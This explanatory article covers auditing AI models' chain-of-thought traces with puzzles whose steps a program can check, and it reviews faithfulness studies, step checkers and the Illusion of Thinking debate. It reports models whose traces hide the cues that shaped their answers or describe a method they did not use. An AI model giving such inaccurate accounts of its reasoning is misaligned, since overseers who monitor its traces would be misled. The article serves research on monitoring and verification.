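# Using constraint puzzles with checkable steps to audit what AI models say about their reasoning

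## What it means to audit a model's stated reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. On a hard question, current models first write out their working, which can run to thousands of words, and then give a short reply. Researchers call this working the trace, or chain of thought. Auditing the trace means checking whether its steps are correct and whether the model used them to reach the answer. These two questions are easy to confuse, but evidence about one is often not evidence about the other.

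A model's trace can be part of the computation that produces its answer. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each token passes once through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only as written text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the trace, which then serves as working memory. Developers build on this when they train reasoning models, which are language models that write a long trace before answering. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. In the plain form of this method, the score depends only on the final answer. A sentence in the trace can therefore persist because it helps produce right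 answers, whether or not it is true.

People want to read a model's reasoning traces because a right answer alone doesn't show whether it came from sound deduction, memory or a lucky regularity in the test. They also want to detect misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading traces for this purpose as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also recommends the practice but acknowledges that a trace isn't guaranteed to match the underlying computation perfectly.

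Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. The standard definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which is about explanations of language software in general. They distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They concluded that human judges cannot measure faithfulness, because judges would have to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. An answer key cannot measure it either, because a faithful account of a wrong prediction should score as well as a faithful account of a right one. Since any explanation is an approximation, they wanted the field to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

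Reliance is the causal dependence of the answer on the written steps. It is narrower than faithfulness and easier to test, since an auditor can change a step, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. Reliance does not guarantee faithfulness, because an answer might depend on the words of a trace in a way that no reader would guess from their meaning. Korbak and colleagues raise this possibility, though they expect current models to use the words much as people do.

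### Four families of puzzle

Puzzles are useful here because a program can check each step as well as the final answer. A puzzle's state is its full situation at one moment, and a step either changes that state or asserts something about it. A checker is a program that decides whether a step is correct, with no human or language model as judge.

In Sudoku the solver fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3×3 boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. A proper puzzle has one solution. The state is the partly filled grid. A step may place a digit, rule one out or report what is on the board, and these need different checks. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) contrasts the claim that a certain cell is 9, whose truth depends only on the finished solution, with the claim that column 5 already has a 4, whose truth depends on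 what the solver has filled in so far.

In a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, the solver is given a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and must find values that make the formula true or show that none exist. Test problems are commonly written as a list of clauses that must all hold. For example, given the clauses "a or b" and "not a", a must be false, so b must be true. The state is the values assigned so far plus what remains of the clauses, and a step assigns one more value. Sometimes a clause forces that value, as in this example, and a solution made only of forced steps is called a forward derivation. On harder formulas, the solver may have to search by guessing a value, following it to a contradiction, and going back.

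A planning problem consists of a start state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action, and effects, which hold after it. In the textbook case, the blocks world, blocks stand on a table or on each other, only one may move at a time, and a block with another on top of it cannot move. The state is the list of facts that hold after the actions so far, and a step is one action. Usually several plans reach the goal, so a good step is seldom the only possible one. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for locating failures in traces, therefore also checks whether a correct solution is still reachable from the current state.

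Multi-step arithmetic covers long sums, word problems and games such as the 24 Game, where the player combines given numbers to make 24. A step is one calculation. The state is the set of values computed so far, plus, in the 24 Game, the numbers still unused. Checking 1164 + 64 = 1228 is trivial. In a word problem, though, a checker can confirm that a multiplication is correct without confirming that the right numbers were multiplied.

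### Four claims about one step

Even in a 4×4 Sudoku, with 2×2 boxes and the digits 1 to 4, "the step is correct" can mean several different things.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Row 2 | | | | 2 |
| Row 3 | | 1 | | |
| Row 4 | 4 | | | |

Suppose a model writes that column 4 already holds 1, 2 and 3, so the last cell of row 1 must be 4.

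The weakest claim about this step is that it is legal, meaning that it breaks no rule in the current state. It is legal because there is no other 4 in the row, the column or the box. A stronger claim is that the step is forced, meaning that it holds in every solution consistent with the current state. It is also forced, because row 1 lacks only a 4. A step can be legal without being forced. For example, a 3 in row 2, column 2 breaks no rule, but it leaves only a 4 for the cell to its left, and column 1 already has a 4 further down.

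The model's stated reason for the digit is false. It wrote that the column holds 1, 2 and 3, but the column holds only a 2, and it is the row that holds all three. The digit itself is provably right, so the step passes a checker that looks only at placements but fails one that also checks the reasons. Trace validity means that every step of a trace passes the checker, so how strict a test it is depends on what the checker examines.

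A stated reason can also be true but insufficient. If the model had written that the last cell is 4 because row 1 contains a 1, the premise would be true but the conclusion would not follow from it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call this fault non-entailment and distinguish it from confabulation, in which a false premise supports the conclusion.

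The last claim is that the model relied on the step. The sentence alone cannot establish this. The model may have used the row internally and written "column" by mistake, or it may have reached the 4 some other way and added a typical justification, and the text would be the same in either case. Checking whether a step is legal requires only the rules and the grid, checking whether it is forced requires a solver, and checking whether the stated reason is true requires someone or something to interpret the sentence. Checking whether the model relied on the step requires an experiment on the model. A model can also rely on an illegal step, so reliance does not presuppose the other claims.

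### How validity and faithfulness come apart

A trace can be valid and still not describe the computation. A small, clear case appears in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), in which the company's researchers followed the internal activity of one of its Claude models as it added 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Every line of that method is correct, but the researchers had found a different one at work. (This was an explanation after the fact, not a trace written before the answer. On another problem, the square root of 0.64, the same techniques found internal activity that matched the trace.)

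Cox and colleagues studied the traces themselves. They recorded the internal activations of five small models at the last token before the trace began, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a fact from activations, to predict the final yes-or-no answer. On questions about anachronisms and social norms, the probe scored above 0.98 for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. In 18 of 20 pairings of model and task, replacing the whole trace with dots changed at most 20% of answers. In those pairings the model seems to have had a shortcut, a way to reach the answer without using the written steps.

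The result has two limits. First, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes the final answer from the candidate that the model is about to write. A probe inside a trace may be picking up that candidate, so an answer it can read is not necessarily a decision the model has already made. Second, Cox and colleagues' scores were much lower, between 0.69 and 0.88, on logical deduction, the closest of their four tasks to a constraint puzzle. Writing a trace also tended to raise accuracy the most on that task, so the other three tasks don't justify assuming that puzzle traces play no part in producing the answer.

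A trace written after the model has fixed its answer is more likely to be unfaithful, but it could still describe accurately how the model reached that answer.

The opposite case is a trace that is invalid but faithful. Suppose the model's activations misrepresent row 1 of the small grid as 1, 2, 4, and the trace accordingly gives the missing digit as 3. The step is illegal, but it accurately records what went wrong, so someone debugging the model would learn more from it than from a tidy derivation composed afterwards. For this reason, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) separate the two properties in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, where a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. However, one of the two definitions in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if the steps and the solution both match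 the correct ones, so an accurate record of a mistake counts as unfaithful. Anyone comparing published faithfulness rates needs to check which definition each one uses.

### The tests of 2023 and what they lacked

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for testing faithfulness. In one, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in the prompts for difficult test questions. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), some cues were patterns in the position of the right answers among the worked examples, and others were answers attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted toward the cue, but their traces gave other reasons and didn't mention it. Researchers still run tests of this kind. Young tested 12 models and found that the share of traces that mentioned the cue's influence ranged from about 40% to 90%. Such a test shows that something missing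 from the trace affected the answer, but not whether the sentences in the trace affected it.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues examined whether a model's answers depend on the sentences in its reasoning trace. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tests, cut its traces off after each sentence in turn, and had it answer immediately. The trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, which the model could apparently answer without it.

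In a second experiment, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two and got 7.2%, the right answer. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model relied on the false figure and computed 6%. This was not among the options, and the model picked 4.67%. The two experiments ranked the eight tasks in nearly the same order.

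Reliance on the trace also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, where the experimenters could control the difficulty, larger models depended less on the trace, as did models given easier sums. A finding about how much one model relies on its trace for one task therefore may not hold for another model or task.

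These tests provided little information about single steps. Each "step" was a sentence, which may contain several claims or none, and a trace had about four. Another language model wrote the mistakes, and Lanham and colleagues estimated that at least 80% were plausible, so up to a fifth may not have been. For most questions, the experimenters also could not compute which answer an edit should produce. They could count changed answers, but generally could not tell whether an answer followed from the altered step or had merely been disturbed by the edit. Later work has mostly examined whole responses, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) observes. Benchmarks for multi-step logic do not necessarily help because, as Berdoz and colleagues point out, many express the intermediate steps in free-form language that no program can check against a state.

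Puzzles provide a reference point for checking a model's stated reasoning. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a test built on logic puzzles, checks each move separately and returns an error message that identifies which rule was broken and where. Because the exact state of the puzzle is known at every step, an experimenter can change one digit and work out what should follow, and can score a probe against the actual contents of a cell.

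Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning to compare with the trace. A Sudoku checker does not provide this second kind of ground truth either, because it has access to the grid but not to the model. It also needs definite moves, whereas models write prose, so something has to translate the prose into moves before checking can begin.

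## How a program checks each step of a puzzle

To check a trace, a program parses the text into claims about the puzzle, replays them in order to get the puzzle's state at each point, tests each claim against that state, and records the location and type of the first error. Replaying and testing are exact, but parsing often isn't.

### Turning prose into claims

One way to make each step checkable is to have the model write in a form that a program can read. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) allows one claim per turn in a fixed pattern, such as "DEDUCE: Alice, pet, Cat". *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model pair its explanations with formal statements for Z3, a widely used logic solver. A fixed format may disturb the reasoning, though. In a *SymStep* test of 35 algebra questions, a model got 31 right when it wrote an ordinary trace and 23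 right when it used the one-claim format.

The other way is to let the model write freely and translate its reasoning into a checkable form afterwards. Berdoz and colleagues extract claims with fixed rules and a language model, then check each claim against an executable version of the puzzle and label it correct, wrong, unverifiable or tentative. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates the reasoning trace into a small programming language in which each step lists the earlier steps it depends on.

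A translator that has seen the trace may leave out a rule that the trace breaks, which hides the error. Zhong and colleagues therefore have a language model extract the rules and starting facts from the problem alone before a second call translates the trace. After up to five rounds of error reports and repairs, the two-call version solved 94.67% of robot planning tasks, compared with 88.44% for a single call, but it did slightly worse on kinship puzzles. These figures measure final answers, so they are only indirect evidence of translation quality.

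Ali and colleagues have the model whose steps they check also translate the clues. Their program confirms that the translated puzzle has exactly one answer, which catches many mistakes. But a mistranslated clue can still yield a puzzle with one answer, and the solver then tests every step against the wrong puzzle.

### Legal and forced digits in Sudoku

To check that a digit is legal, the program only has to search its row, column and box for the same digit. To test whether a digit v is forced, the program adds the statement "this cell is not v" to the puzzle and runs a solver. If there is no solution, the cell must be v. In the 4×4 grid shown earlier, adding "the last cell of row 1 is not 4" leaves no solution, so the 4 is forced, but adding "row 2, column 2 is not 3" still leaves a solution, so the 3 is not.

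This test can go wrong if the model has already misplaced a digit. The grid may then have no solution, so adding "not v" also gives no solution, whatever v is, and every digit passes as forced. Ali and colleagues avoid this by running two queries against the original rules and clues. A step is valid only if the puzzle is solvable with the step added and unsolvable with its negation added.

A proper Sudoku has only one solution, so every correct digit follows from the starting clues. The solver therefore cannot distinguish a deduction from a lucky guess. To tell them apart, an auditor has to test the stated reasons. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns the premises and the conclusion into formulas, and Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

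A forced step may also be useless. "Row 1 contains a 4 somewhere" is true of every 4×4 Sudoku, and a model could make many such statements without failing a check. Ali and colleagues count a step as novel only if it is valid, does not follow from the general rules alone, does not repeat a clue and is not implied by earlier accepted steps. They rewarded small models for novel steps during training and penalized contradictions. On logic grid puzzles, accuracy was up to 15.43 percentage points higher than with the best training method that rewarded only outcomes.

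### Propagation and guessing in satisfiability problems

When all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the last must be true. Applying this rule until nothing changes is called unit propagation. If every alternative in some clause is false, the current assignment contains a contradiction, and the solver backtracks to an earlier guess.

A small puzzle might have four clauses: (a or b), (not a or c), (not b or c), (not c or d). At the start, unit propagation can't set any variable, because every clause has two unassigned variables. Setting a to true is legal because it doesn't make any clause false. It isn't forced, because the formula also has a solution in which a is false and b, c and d are true.

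The variable c, however, must be true in every solution. If c is false, the second clause makes a false and the third makes b false, which violates the first clause. Since c is true, the fourth clause makes d true as well. A solver finds this by assuming c is false and propagating to a contradiction, but unit propagation from the starting position does not derive it.

| First step | Breaks a clause at once? | Contradiction after propagation? | Solution with the opposite value? | Verdict |
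|---|---|---|---|---|
| a true | No | No | Yes | Legal, not forced |
| c true | No | No | No | Legal and forced |
| c false | No | Yes | Yes | Legal, but a dead end |
| d true | No | No | No | Legal and forced |

The verdict on a step depends on how much the checker infers. A program that only looks for broken clauses accepts "c is false", but one that propagates rejects it. A program that accepts only what propagation can derive from the starting clauses would reject "c is true" as unsupported, even though it is provably correct.

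### Actions and calculations

In planning puzzles, the checker keeps a list of facts and looks up each action's preconditions in it. Suppose block A is on block B, and B and C are on the table. A plan that begins by moving B onto C fails at the first step, because A is on top of B. If the plan first puts A on the table, the checker updates the list, and moving B onto C then passes.

Some conditions apply to the whole plan. Zhong and colleagues separate constraints that must hold in every state, such as a robot staying out of a forbidden cell, from goals that must hold only at the end. A checker that demanded the goal at every step would reject nearly every plan at its first action. (For a trace that imitates a search algorithm such as A*, the replayed state is the algorithm's own record of the positions it has examined.)

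To check arithmetic, the checker builds a dependency graph, which links each computed value to its inputs, and recomputes the values in order. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 15 pens, and a trace gives 12 × 8 = 98 and then 98 − 15 = 83. The subtraction is correct given 98, but the product should be 96, so the shop has 81 pens left. The program in *VeryTrace* evaluates each expression with the trace's own earlier values, so it would flag only the multiplication. A checker that recomputed everything from the original problem would flag both lines. The graph also shows circular reasoning and steps that use a result before the trace has established it.

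### Recording the first error

One of the two lines about pens is a mistake and the other is a consequence of it, so they should be counted separately. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of model errors on familiar puzzles, calls a step a deductive failure if it draws a wrong conclusion from a correct premise, and a compounded failure if the premise was already wrong.

Many checkers avoid the problem by stopping at the first error. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines a checker that examines the first step, then the first two, and so on, and returns the first step it rejects. The definition allows any verdict on later steps, because it only requires the checker to judge whether a step follows from correct predecessors. Berdoz and colleagues locate the first error by depth, the length of the longest chain of inferences leading to it. Its position in the text would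 be misleading, because a model may restate the whole board before it infers anything.

### Pencil Puzzle Bench

In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, released in March 2026, the model sends its moves as coordinates, such as a left click at column 3, row 5, so the program doesn't need to parse prose. Its rules engine comes from software that human solvers use on a Japanese puzzle site. The engine checks the board, applies the move, looks for new violations and tests whether the puzzle is complete. It checks the rules for each kind of puzzle in a set order, with local rules before global ones. If a Sudoku row contains two 7s, the engine returns "Duplicate number in row" and highlights the cells.

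A correct move can also trigger such a message. In norinori, another puzzle in the set, the solver shades cells in adjacent pairs. Shading the first cell of a correct pair breaks the rule that every shaded cell needs a shaded neighbor, until the solver shades the second. Conversely, a wrong Sudoku digit passes as long as it duplicates nothing, and the engine may not report a problem until many moves later. The messages show which rule the board currently breaks, but an auditor still needs the solution to find the move that caused the problem.

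The benchmark consists of 300 puzzles of 20 kinds, taken from a collection of 62,231, and a solver confirmed that each has exactly one solution. All 51 models attempted the puzzles in a single reply. Most also attempted a smaller set with tools for making moves, checking the board and starting over. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting scored best with tools. On one set of 84 puzzles, it solved 20.2% in a single reply and 56.0% (47 puzzles) with tools. Technical failures such as timeouts ended 29 of the other 37 attempts with tools, so the model itself failed on only 8. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved 1 of the 300 puzzles in a single reply and 9 of 30 with tools.

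Error messages probably account for part of this improvement, but the tools also allowed far more attempts. The announcement from Approximate Labs, the company behind the test, describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 restarted one puzzle 62 times before solving it (*Pencil Puzzle Benchmark*, 2026). The scores do not isolate the effect of step checks. They also do not measure whether the models' stated reasons are accurate, because the engine checks only the board.

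### SymStep

*SymStep* is about logic grid puzzles, in which clues determine, for example, who owns which pet and lives in which house. The program keeps a list of possible values for each person and attribute. When the model claims that Alice has the cat, the program crosses the cat off everyone else's list. If only one value remains on a list, the program fills it in and continues. This is another form of unit propagation. If a list becomes empty, the program rejects the claim and reports the conflict. A second version adds a hint after each accepted claim, naming the unsettled item with the fewest remaining values.

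With Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the system solved 28 of 35 puzzles from a published collection, and 34 with hints. Haiku alone solved none, whether it answered directly or wrote an ordinary trace. That baseline is hard to believe, because 18 of the puzzles had only two houses and three or four attributes, so a blind guess would be right one time in eight or sixteen. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that their answer parser misread the longer replies of a larger model, Claude Sonnet. A similar fault may have lowered Haiku's score.

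They also tested the parts of the system separately, running six puzzles three times each. Haiku solved the puzzle in all 18 runs with hints alone and in 72% of runs with checking alone. In the failed runs, it stalled without contradicting itself. The hints draw on the program's own deductions, which filled in about 60% of all assignments, so the high scores reflect the work of both the model and the program.

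This check is weak for an audit because a trace made up entirely of accepted claims can be wrong from the first line. The program's lists start with every value open and do not include the clues, so it compares each claim only with earlier accepted claims. If a clue puts Bob in the blue house and the model's first claim puts him in the red one, the program accepts the claim and returns "Correct deduction accepted". Usmanova and colleagues state that they guarantee consistency, but not that a claim follows from the clues. Under the same policy, "c is false" would pass as a first step in the four-clause example.

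### Where checking fails

Translating free prose into a form the program can check can introduce errors. "This one could be 4" and "this one is 4" are different claims, and "this one" may refer to any of several cells. If the translator guesses wrong, the checker may reject a good step or accept a bad one. Balcan and colleagues consider false acceptance the worse mistake when a checker guides a model, because the model then builds on the error, while a false rejection often requires only another attempt. In an audit, both mistakes distort the result. Unverifiable claims also affect the result, because counting them as errors lowers the measured validity and dropping them usually raises it.

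Some steps cannot be translated into a form that a program can execute. Zhong and colleagues use a language model to check these steps, and some studies of satisfiability traces use one to check every step. The verdict then depends on another model's judgment, which the checker was supposed to avoid.

Models also skip steps. A trace may go straight from a half-filled grid to a digit that takes five deductions to establish. The solver shows that the digit is forced, but a program that tests only the stated premises marks it as unsupported. Skipped steps cause more trouble in planning puzzles. If the trace omits the move that puts A on the table, the replay still has A on top of B, and the checker marks the next action as an error when the model may only have left the earlier move out of the trace.

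Abandoned branches cause the most trouble in long traces. As Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, a Sudoku solver sometimes guesses and goes back if the guess fails. Consider the trace "Suppose c is false. Then a and b are false, which breaks the first clause. So c is true." The argument is sound, but a program that reads the first sentence as an assertion records an error. To avoid this, the checker can copy the puzzle's state when an assumption begins, test the following steps in the copy, and discard the copy when the model reaches a contradiction. The checker then has to recognize where the assumption begins and ends, and the model may not mark either point. Berdoz and colleagues use a "tentative" label that keeps such claims from counting as plain mistakes.

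### Scoring a whole trace

A trace is valid only if every step is correct, so validity depends heavily on the trace's length. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ. Yu and colleagues use the same formula for the accuracy of a simplified solver that never backtracks. With 50 steps and a 99% chance of getting each one right, the probability of a valid trace is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. A researcher could therefore describe the same model as 99% correct per step or as producing an invalid trace about 40% of the time.

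| Steps in the trace | Fully valid at 99% per step | Fully valid at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 81.9% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60.6% |

Models tend to produce longer traces on harder puzzles. In tests by Berdoz and colleagues, GPT-5's average output grew from about 4,150 tokens on trivial puzzles to about 19,860 on the hardest. An all-or-nothing score would therefore tend to be lower on the hardest puzzles than on trivial ones, even if the model's individual steps were equally reliable.

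The checker's mistakes compound in the same way. If it wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, only about 60.5% of fully correct 50-step traces will pass. Per-step scores can be too lenient instead, since a 50-step trace with one fatal error still scores 98%.

Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose nine traces in ten are perfect and the tenth has an error rate of 10% per step. The average per-step score is again 99%, but about 90% of 50-step traces are now fully valid. An auditor therefore needs the distribution of errors across traces, not just the per-step average, to tell whether a model makes occasional errors on all puzzles or fails badly on a few.

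## Checking moves in planning puzzles

In a planning puzzle every step is a move, so a program can replay a model's solution without interpreting prose. In the best-known audit of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles of increasing size. They ran the models' solutions through simulators, including solutions that one model had tried in its reasoning traces. The paper started a public argument over whether such models reason at all, and the team later revised it in response to critics.

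### The puzzles and the simulators

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In checker jumping, red checkers at the left end of a row must swap places with blue checkers at the right end, with one empty cell between them. A checker may slide forward into the empty cell or jump over one checker of the other color to reach it, but it may not move backward. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In the fourth puzzle, blocks world, the solver merges two stacks of blocks into one in a set order.

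| Puzzle | What N counts | Fewest moves | Where accuracy fell to about zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2^N − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker jumping | Checkers of each color | (N + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River crossing | Actor–agent pairs | 11 for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks world | Blocks | Roughly proportional to N | About 30 blocks |

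The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with counterparts that don't write long traces. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini on final answers only, because OpenAI does not show its traces. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. These models all date from the winter of 2024–25, so their accuracy results are out of date, but the method and the error patterns are still of interest.

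The model was prompted to write out the complete list of moves whenever it explored a possible solution. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a pattern-matching program then extracted each list from the trace, recorded its position and passed it to the simulator. For the Tower of Hanoi, the simulator checks that the peg exists and holds a disk, that the named disk is on top, and that it would not land on a smaller disk. It records the first illegal move or, if every move is legal, compares the final position with the goal.

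A puzzle can become unsolvable before the first illegal move. In checker jumping with two checkers of each color, if the inner red checker slides into the gap and the outer red one slides up behind it, both moves are legal, but the gap is now at the far left and nothing can move into it. The simulator would flag whatever move came third, although the second move made the puzzle unsolvable.

The simulators also don't check the sentences around the move lists. In one trace printed in the paper, for river crossing with two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered sending the first pair across and having the agent row back. It rejected the idea because the second actor would then be with the first agent but without their own. This was false, because the second agent was on the same bank. Later in the trace, the model began its final solution with the same two moves and raised no objection. It then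 broke the rule on the third move and declared the solution correct, even though the prompt had included a valid solution to the two-pair puzzle as an example of the format. The simulator catches the illegal third move, but nothing checks the earlier false objection.

This audit therefore checks correctness and bears on faithfulness only indirectly, through oddities like this one. The model later made the same moves it had objected to, so its objection may not have reflected whatever determined those moves, but we can't establish that from a single trace.

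### Where the correct solutions appear

On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote a correct solution early and then wrote incorrect ones, which Shojaee and colleagues call overthinking. On puzzles of medium difficulty, it wrote incorrect solutions first and correct ones mostly late in its reasoning trace. On the hardest puzzles, it wrote no correct solutions and often stayed with an early wrong one. In the Tower of Hanoi, the share of correct solutions fell or fluctuated through the trace with up to 4 disks, rose slightly with 5 to 7, and stayed near zero with 8 or more.

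The counting method probably exaggerates the overthinking, because the program kept only the first appearance of each move list in a trace. In another printed trace, the model solved the two-disk Tower of Hanoi in three moves and then went through the same solution six more times, but the program counted none of the repeats. If a model finds the answer early and keeps rechecking it, those rechecks add nothing correct to the later part of the trace, while any new wrong list there still counts. The repetition wastes tokens, but it isn't a drift from right answers to wrong ones. The results for medium and hard puzzles don't have this problem, although they also come from a single model.

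### The first wrong move

The models usually went wrong long before the end of a solution. In Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, which takes 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50. With 10 disks it came around move 100 of 1,023, and with 12 disks Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50. In river crossing with three pairs, the same model failed as early as move 4 of 11.

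These positions matter because of an objection from the same month. Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models were running out of space, or stopping early to save it. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. Lawsen calculated that at about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. The revised Apple paper therefore drops all results above 12 disks.

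But the collapse came at 8 or 9 disks, as Lawsen acknowledges, and a full 8-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen responds that models misjudge their own limits and cut their lists of moves short. That could explain an incomplete list, but not an illegal move at position 40.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues), a replication first released in July 2025, tested the objection directly. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at 4 disks. In most of those runs, the models made no illegal moves but moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal, so a checker that tests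 only legality would have found no errors.

Another explanation is that small errors add up over a long solution. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a variant in which models write the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle, with the disk labels shuffled to rule out memorized solutions. As the number of moves grew, accuracy collapsed in the same way, and a formula for accumulating random errors fitted the curve. Shojaee and colleagues had tried to exclude chance by having DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token. The collapse remained, and in the Tower of Hanoi it came at 8 disks instead of 9. This rules out random token choice as the cause but not accumulating errors, because a model can make small mistakes even when it always picks the most probable token.

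A constant error rate does not fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, however. The model was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, the error rate is about 0.17% per move, and the model should complete the 255 moves for 8 disks without error about 66% of the time. It almost always failed. Either its error rate per move rose with the number of disks, or it had memorized the small cases.

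### Impossible crossings and solutions as code

Lawsen's strongest point is that the original paper included river-crossing puzzles with no solution and scored every attempt at them as a failure. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. The simulators checked moves but not whether a solution existed. The revision keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and bases its argument on the failures with three pairs.

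Those failures were specific to the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, the capacity Apple used for three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues report that with a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs. Such a solution takes almost 200 moves but needs little planning, since two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, over and over, without anyone leaving their agent. The hardest settings were 4 and 5 pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves in a solution is therefore a poor measure of difficulty and a poor basis for comparing collapse points across puzzles.

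Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, though Lawsen admits there were few trials. This shows that the models know the procedure, a standard programming exercise, but not that they can carry it out over hundreds of moves. A program also gives an auditor no sequence of states to check.

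Shojaee and colleagues also tried to separate execution from search, by putting an algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before, and they concluded that the models struggle even to execute given steps. That conclusion is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, where the pseudocode determines every move. For checker jumping, however, the pseudocode tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model that followed it still had to search, so the checker-jumping test doesn't isolate execution.

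### Trace length near the collapse

As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer traces until shortly before accuracy collapsed, then shorter ones, even though they were mostly well below the token limit. The drop in length was clearest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning effort can grow only up to a limit.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw a similar drop with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they warn that total tokens can be misleading when a model solves a puzzle in stages. A run that breaks a rule at the first stage ends there and uses few tokens, however hard the puzzle. They prefer the average number of tokens per request, which also fell once the puzzle was too hard. They interpret this as the model giving up, but that is a guess.

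Berdoz and colleagues report mixed results on how GPT-5's output length changes as logic puzzles get harder. On Mosaic, a shading puzzle, average output fell from about 21,900 tokens at normal difficulty, where the model solved four of five puzzles, to about 8,900 at the hard level, where it solved none. On Keen, an arithmetic relative of Sudoku, average output rose from about 13,800 to 40,000 tokens as the score fell from five of five to zero. Traces therefore get shorter near the point of failure for some models on some puzzles, but not in general.

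### Newer models on the same puzzles

By 2026, better models and methods had moved the collapse to much larger puzzles. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, o4-mini and two open-weight models on the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping, giving them the winning strategy in the prompt. In one condition, each move was a separate request containing only the current position, which let the researchers measure the error rate of each move.

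In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare on every move. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In checker jumping, models made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time. These error-prone moves differed between models. Majority voting corrects scattered errors but not consistent ones, so its results were erratic. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each color, all with 14, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. Hard positions of this kind could also explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed earlier on a larger Tower of Hanoi than on a smaller one, although Pushkin and Abbé found none in that puzzle.

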